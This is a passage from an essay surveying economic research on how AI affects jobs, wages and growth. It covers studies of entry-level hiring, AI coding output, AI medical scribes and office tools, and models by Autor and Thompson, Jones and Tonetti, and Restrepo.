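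Skeptics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology firms, which hire many young programmers, were already cutting back after a hiring boom. The pattern persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so these factors are less likely to explain all of it. Still, employers chose when to adopt AI, and payroll records don't show whether AI was the reason they hired fewer graduates.

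The payroll study also poses a problem for the expertise model. Autor and Thompson expect AI to take over the basic programming that is a junior engineer's most expert task. In their model, that should lower entry-level pay but could increase employment, because more people would qualify. But in the payroll records, young people's employment fell and their pay changed little. Employers may have stopped needing beginners for some work, which is closer to what happened to telephone operators than to inventory clerks.

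If firms stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced people. Autor and Thompson expect other forms of training, such as apprenticeships and simulators, to fill the gap, but a firm that expects AI agents to do senior work within a few years has little reason to pay for them.

### More code, but not much more used software

Programming is the best current test of whether cheaper work leads people to buy more of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The study was not a randomized experiment, but the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

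The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code; agents that work alongside a developer; and agents that work alone. The table shows a developer's output after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| Stage of software production | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
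| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose writing code and reviewing it count equally in making software, and reviewing stays fixed. At that elasticity, 2.8 times as much code would raise software output by 24 percent, and an unlimited amount by only 26 percent.

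A forecaster who looked only at commits would repeat Leontief and Duchin's mistake about typists. Software companies could do without 64 of every 100 developers if they needed the same number of commits as before, but only 23 if they needed the same number of releases. All 100 would stay employed only if customers wanted 30 percent more releases.

It isn't clear whether demand for software is growing. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in four large online stores since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new applications in their first three months. More of the new applications failed to reach even a modest audience. They may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where demand could be growing.

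Strong demand helps workers only if people still do part of the work. If an AI agent does 99.9 percent of the labor in a product, sales have to grow a thousandfold to keep employment steady, and if the agent does all the labor, no growth in sales is enough. More code can mean more work for human reviewers now, but it won't if AI takes over the reviewing.

The human bottleneck may be temporary. In chess, teams of people and computers could beat either alone until computers improved so much that a human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson suggest that something similar may be happening in customer service, where AI tools first helped junior agents learn the job faster.

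### New work that machines can also learn

For most of the twentieth century, a new occupation was reasonably safe from automation at first, because nobody could program a computer to do the work until people had done it long enough to write down the rules. American statistical agencies did not recognize web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018, and people in such jobs earned extra because few others could do the work.

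Autor and Thompson expect AI to create new kinds of expertise too. They reject the belief that there is only so much left for people to master, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy". This is a good objection to the assumption that human work must run out once machines can do today's jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that people will do the new work. An AI system can begin to learn a new task as soon as examples or instructions exist, and sometimes it can start with only what it already knows.

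AI companies provide an example of new work for people. At OpenAI, the number of workweeks spent on safety and alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended, grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked the increase to new hires, staff moving from other work and the aftermath of a July incident involving the company Hugging Face. The people doing this work are few and highly trained. The record since 1980 gives little reason to expect that most displaced office workers will get similar jobs, and AI agents can also do some of this work.

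### Where the saved time goes now

Randomized trials of AI note-taking are a better test of the prediction that automation relieves drudgery than most evidence from the 1980s. The software, often called an AI scribe, listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note, so the physician only has to correct it. It directly addresses the complaint that electronic records turned physicians into data entry clerks.

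Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two AI scribes or their usual method. One scribe cut the time physicians spent on each note by about 10 percent compared with the usual method. The other made no clear difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their appointments, which helps explain the small effect. For a physician who sees 20 patients a day and spends five minutes on each note, a 10 percent saving would be 10 minutes a day.

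In a trial of 66 clinicians in Wisconsin by Afshar and colleagues (2025), those with an AI scribe reported less exhaustion and disengagement, but no significant increase in professional fulfilment. This supports the idea that automation can relieve tedium, but gives less support to the idea that relief makes the rest of the job more rewarding.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. The researchers gave a random selection of them an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of the workers' tasks.

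The workers got some of their evenings back, which is good for them, but there was no sign that they took on the more skilled work that promoters of office automation had predicted. Dillon and colleagues note that the tool went to individuals, which may be why. One worker with an AI tool can write email faster, but she can't redesign her department's jobs. Cabot's upstairs clerks got more interesting work only after their managers reorganized the whole department.

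These trials tested assistants that drafted text for a person. At OpenAI, researchers can hand over whole assignments, and agents are much better at watching training runs than at some of the harder programming. This seems to fit the prediction that automation relieves drudgery, because watching a training run is tedious. But the agents' success on longer tasks more than doubled in seven months, so the skilled work left to people may not remain theirs long enough for anyone to build a career on it.

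### Whether expertise will keep its value

In one of two possible futures that Autor and Thompson describe, AI changes which expertise is valuable, as office computers did, and creates occupations that nobody can yet imagine. In this future, senior programmers earn more as AI takes over routine debugging. Physicians may earn less as AI becomes able to diagnose, while nurse practitioners earn more because they can do work that used to require a physician, if licensing rules allow it.

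The order in which machines take over tasks matters because a job can lose expertise under one technology and regain it under the next. Amazon's inventory systems took over the expert parts of warehouse work and left people to count and carry. If robots now take over the carrying, the remaining jobs could be fewer but more technical and better paid.

In their second future, machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, so human labor loses its scarcity value. Workers now receive around 60 percent of the value that industrialized economies produce, so most people would lose their main source of income. Autor and Thompson doubt that the owners of the machines would share the proceeds generously, and fear that democracy might not survive if most citizens seemed to contribute nothing.

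They are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will have jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050. The history of office work supports their first future much more than their second, but it is weak evidence against the second. Office computers never came close to doing every task, so the history of office computing can't show what happens when machines do.

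For the first future, Autor and Thompson recommend wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. Under one American program, workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade could receive half the difference for a limited time. They returned to work about three months sooner than similar workers without the insurance, and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. Kogan and colleagues found that much of the loss from automation fell on people who changed employers and earned much less. Wage insurance addresses that harm, but it would not help if there were no new jobs to take.

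### Jones and Tonetti: the tasks that hold back growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a reason to expect slower change. They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that each is essential and the scarcest one limits total output. For example, a company with unlimited free software still needs someone to install the wiring.

They first used this idea to explain past growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more equipment and more labor can't explain. Their equation is:

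productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most growth therefore came from moving tasks from people to machines. In the model, at least 87 percent of the growth would have disappeared if businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950.

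That history depends heavily on estimates from ChatGPT, which is an odd way to measure automation. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the tasks in each industry and estimate what share machines had taken over in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

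Computers' share of income is firmer evidence for weak links. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. Computing became so cheap that businesses now spend a smaller share of income on it. Similarly, cheap AI could make the tasks it can't do more valuable.

They calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed:

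new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's income now paid for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 percent of income, so doing it infinitely well would raise output by less than 1 percent. If AI did all cognitive work, and that work earned a third of income, output would rise by about 19 percent (Jones and Tonetti give 18).

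The result depends heavily on σ. Automating all cognitive work raises output by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. The estimate of 0.25 from software development supports a low value, but it describes how AI and people worked together between 2022 and 2026, when people still had to review most of what AI produced.

The calculation also assumes that every other task stays unchanged. Jones and Tonetti relax that assumption by letting automation speed up research, which then speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite in the model by around 2060. They call this second explosion "notably slow", though it would happen before today's graduates retired.

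Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates weak links with computers that invert matrices very quickly while people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That was true of every computer in the 1990s but is less true of agents that help generate research ideas. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, names weak links as the main reason economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore more about how long people will remain the bottleneck than about whether bottlenecks exist.

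### Restrepo: pay when machines can do all essential work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that the other condition fails completely, so computers can do all economically valuable work. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth to continue unhindered, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power grows, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

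People usually expect some jobs to survive because computers can't do them, as with the tasks people kept in the 1990s. In Restrepo's model, people may instead keep tasks that aren't worth the computing power to automate. Fortune (2026) reports that he suggested machines may never take over many of the tasks people do now, because growth may not depend on those tasks.

Workers can keep their jobs and still lose pay. Restrepo finds that wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose an AI system needs two hours of processor time to do what an accountant does in one hour, and processor time is worth $10 an hour in other uses. An employer won't pay the accountant more than $20 an hour. If better software cuts the processor time to 15 minutes, the limit drops to $2.50, unless processor time has become more valuable.

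In Autor, Levy and Murnane's task model, the price of computing limited pay only for routine work. Restrepo extends this limit to all work, so a displaced clerk can no longer avoid it by moving to a more skilled task.

He also finds that labor's share of national income approaches zero, though this doesn't necessarily mean lower wages. If an economy grows from $100 to $10,000 and workers' total pay doubles from $60 to $120, their share falls from 60 percent to 1.2 percent even though they are better off. Almost all of the new income goes to whoever owns the computers. Autor and Thompson suggest giving everyone a substantial stake in such assets from birth, which they call universal basic capital.

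When Jones and Tonetti stop automation at its 1950 level in their model, machines keep improving but their share of income falls almost to zero, because the tasks that people do are scarce and essential. In Restrepo's model, people have no essential tasks left, and labor's share falls to zero instead. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining advanced AI in economic terms. However, his predictions concern a world that already has abundant computing power, and they don't cover how long it will take to get there or what will happen to today's accountants on the way.
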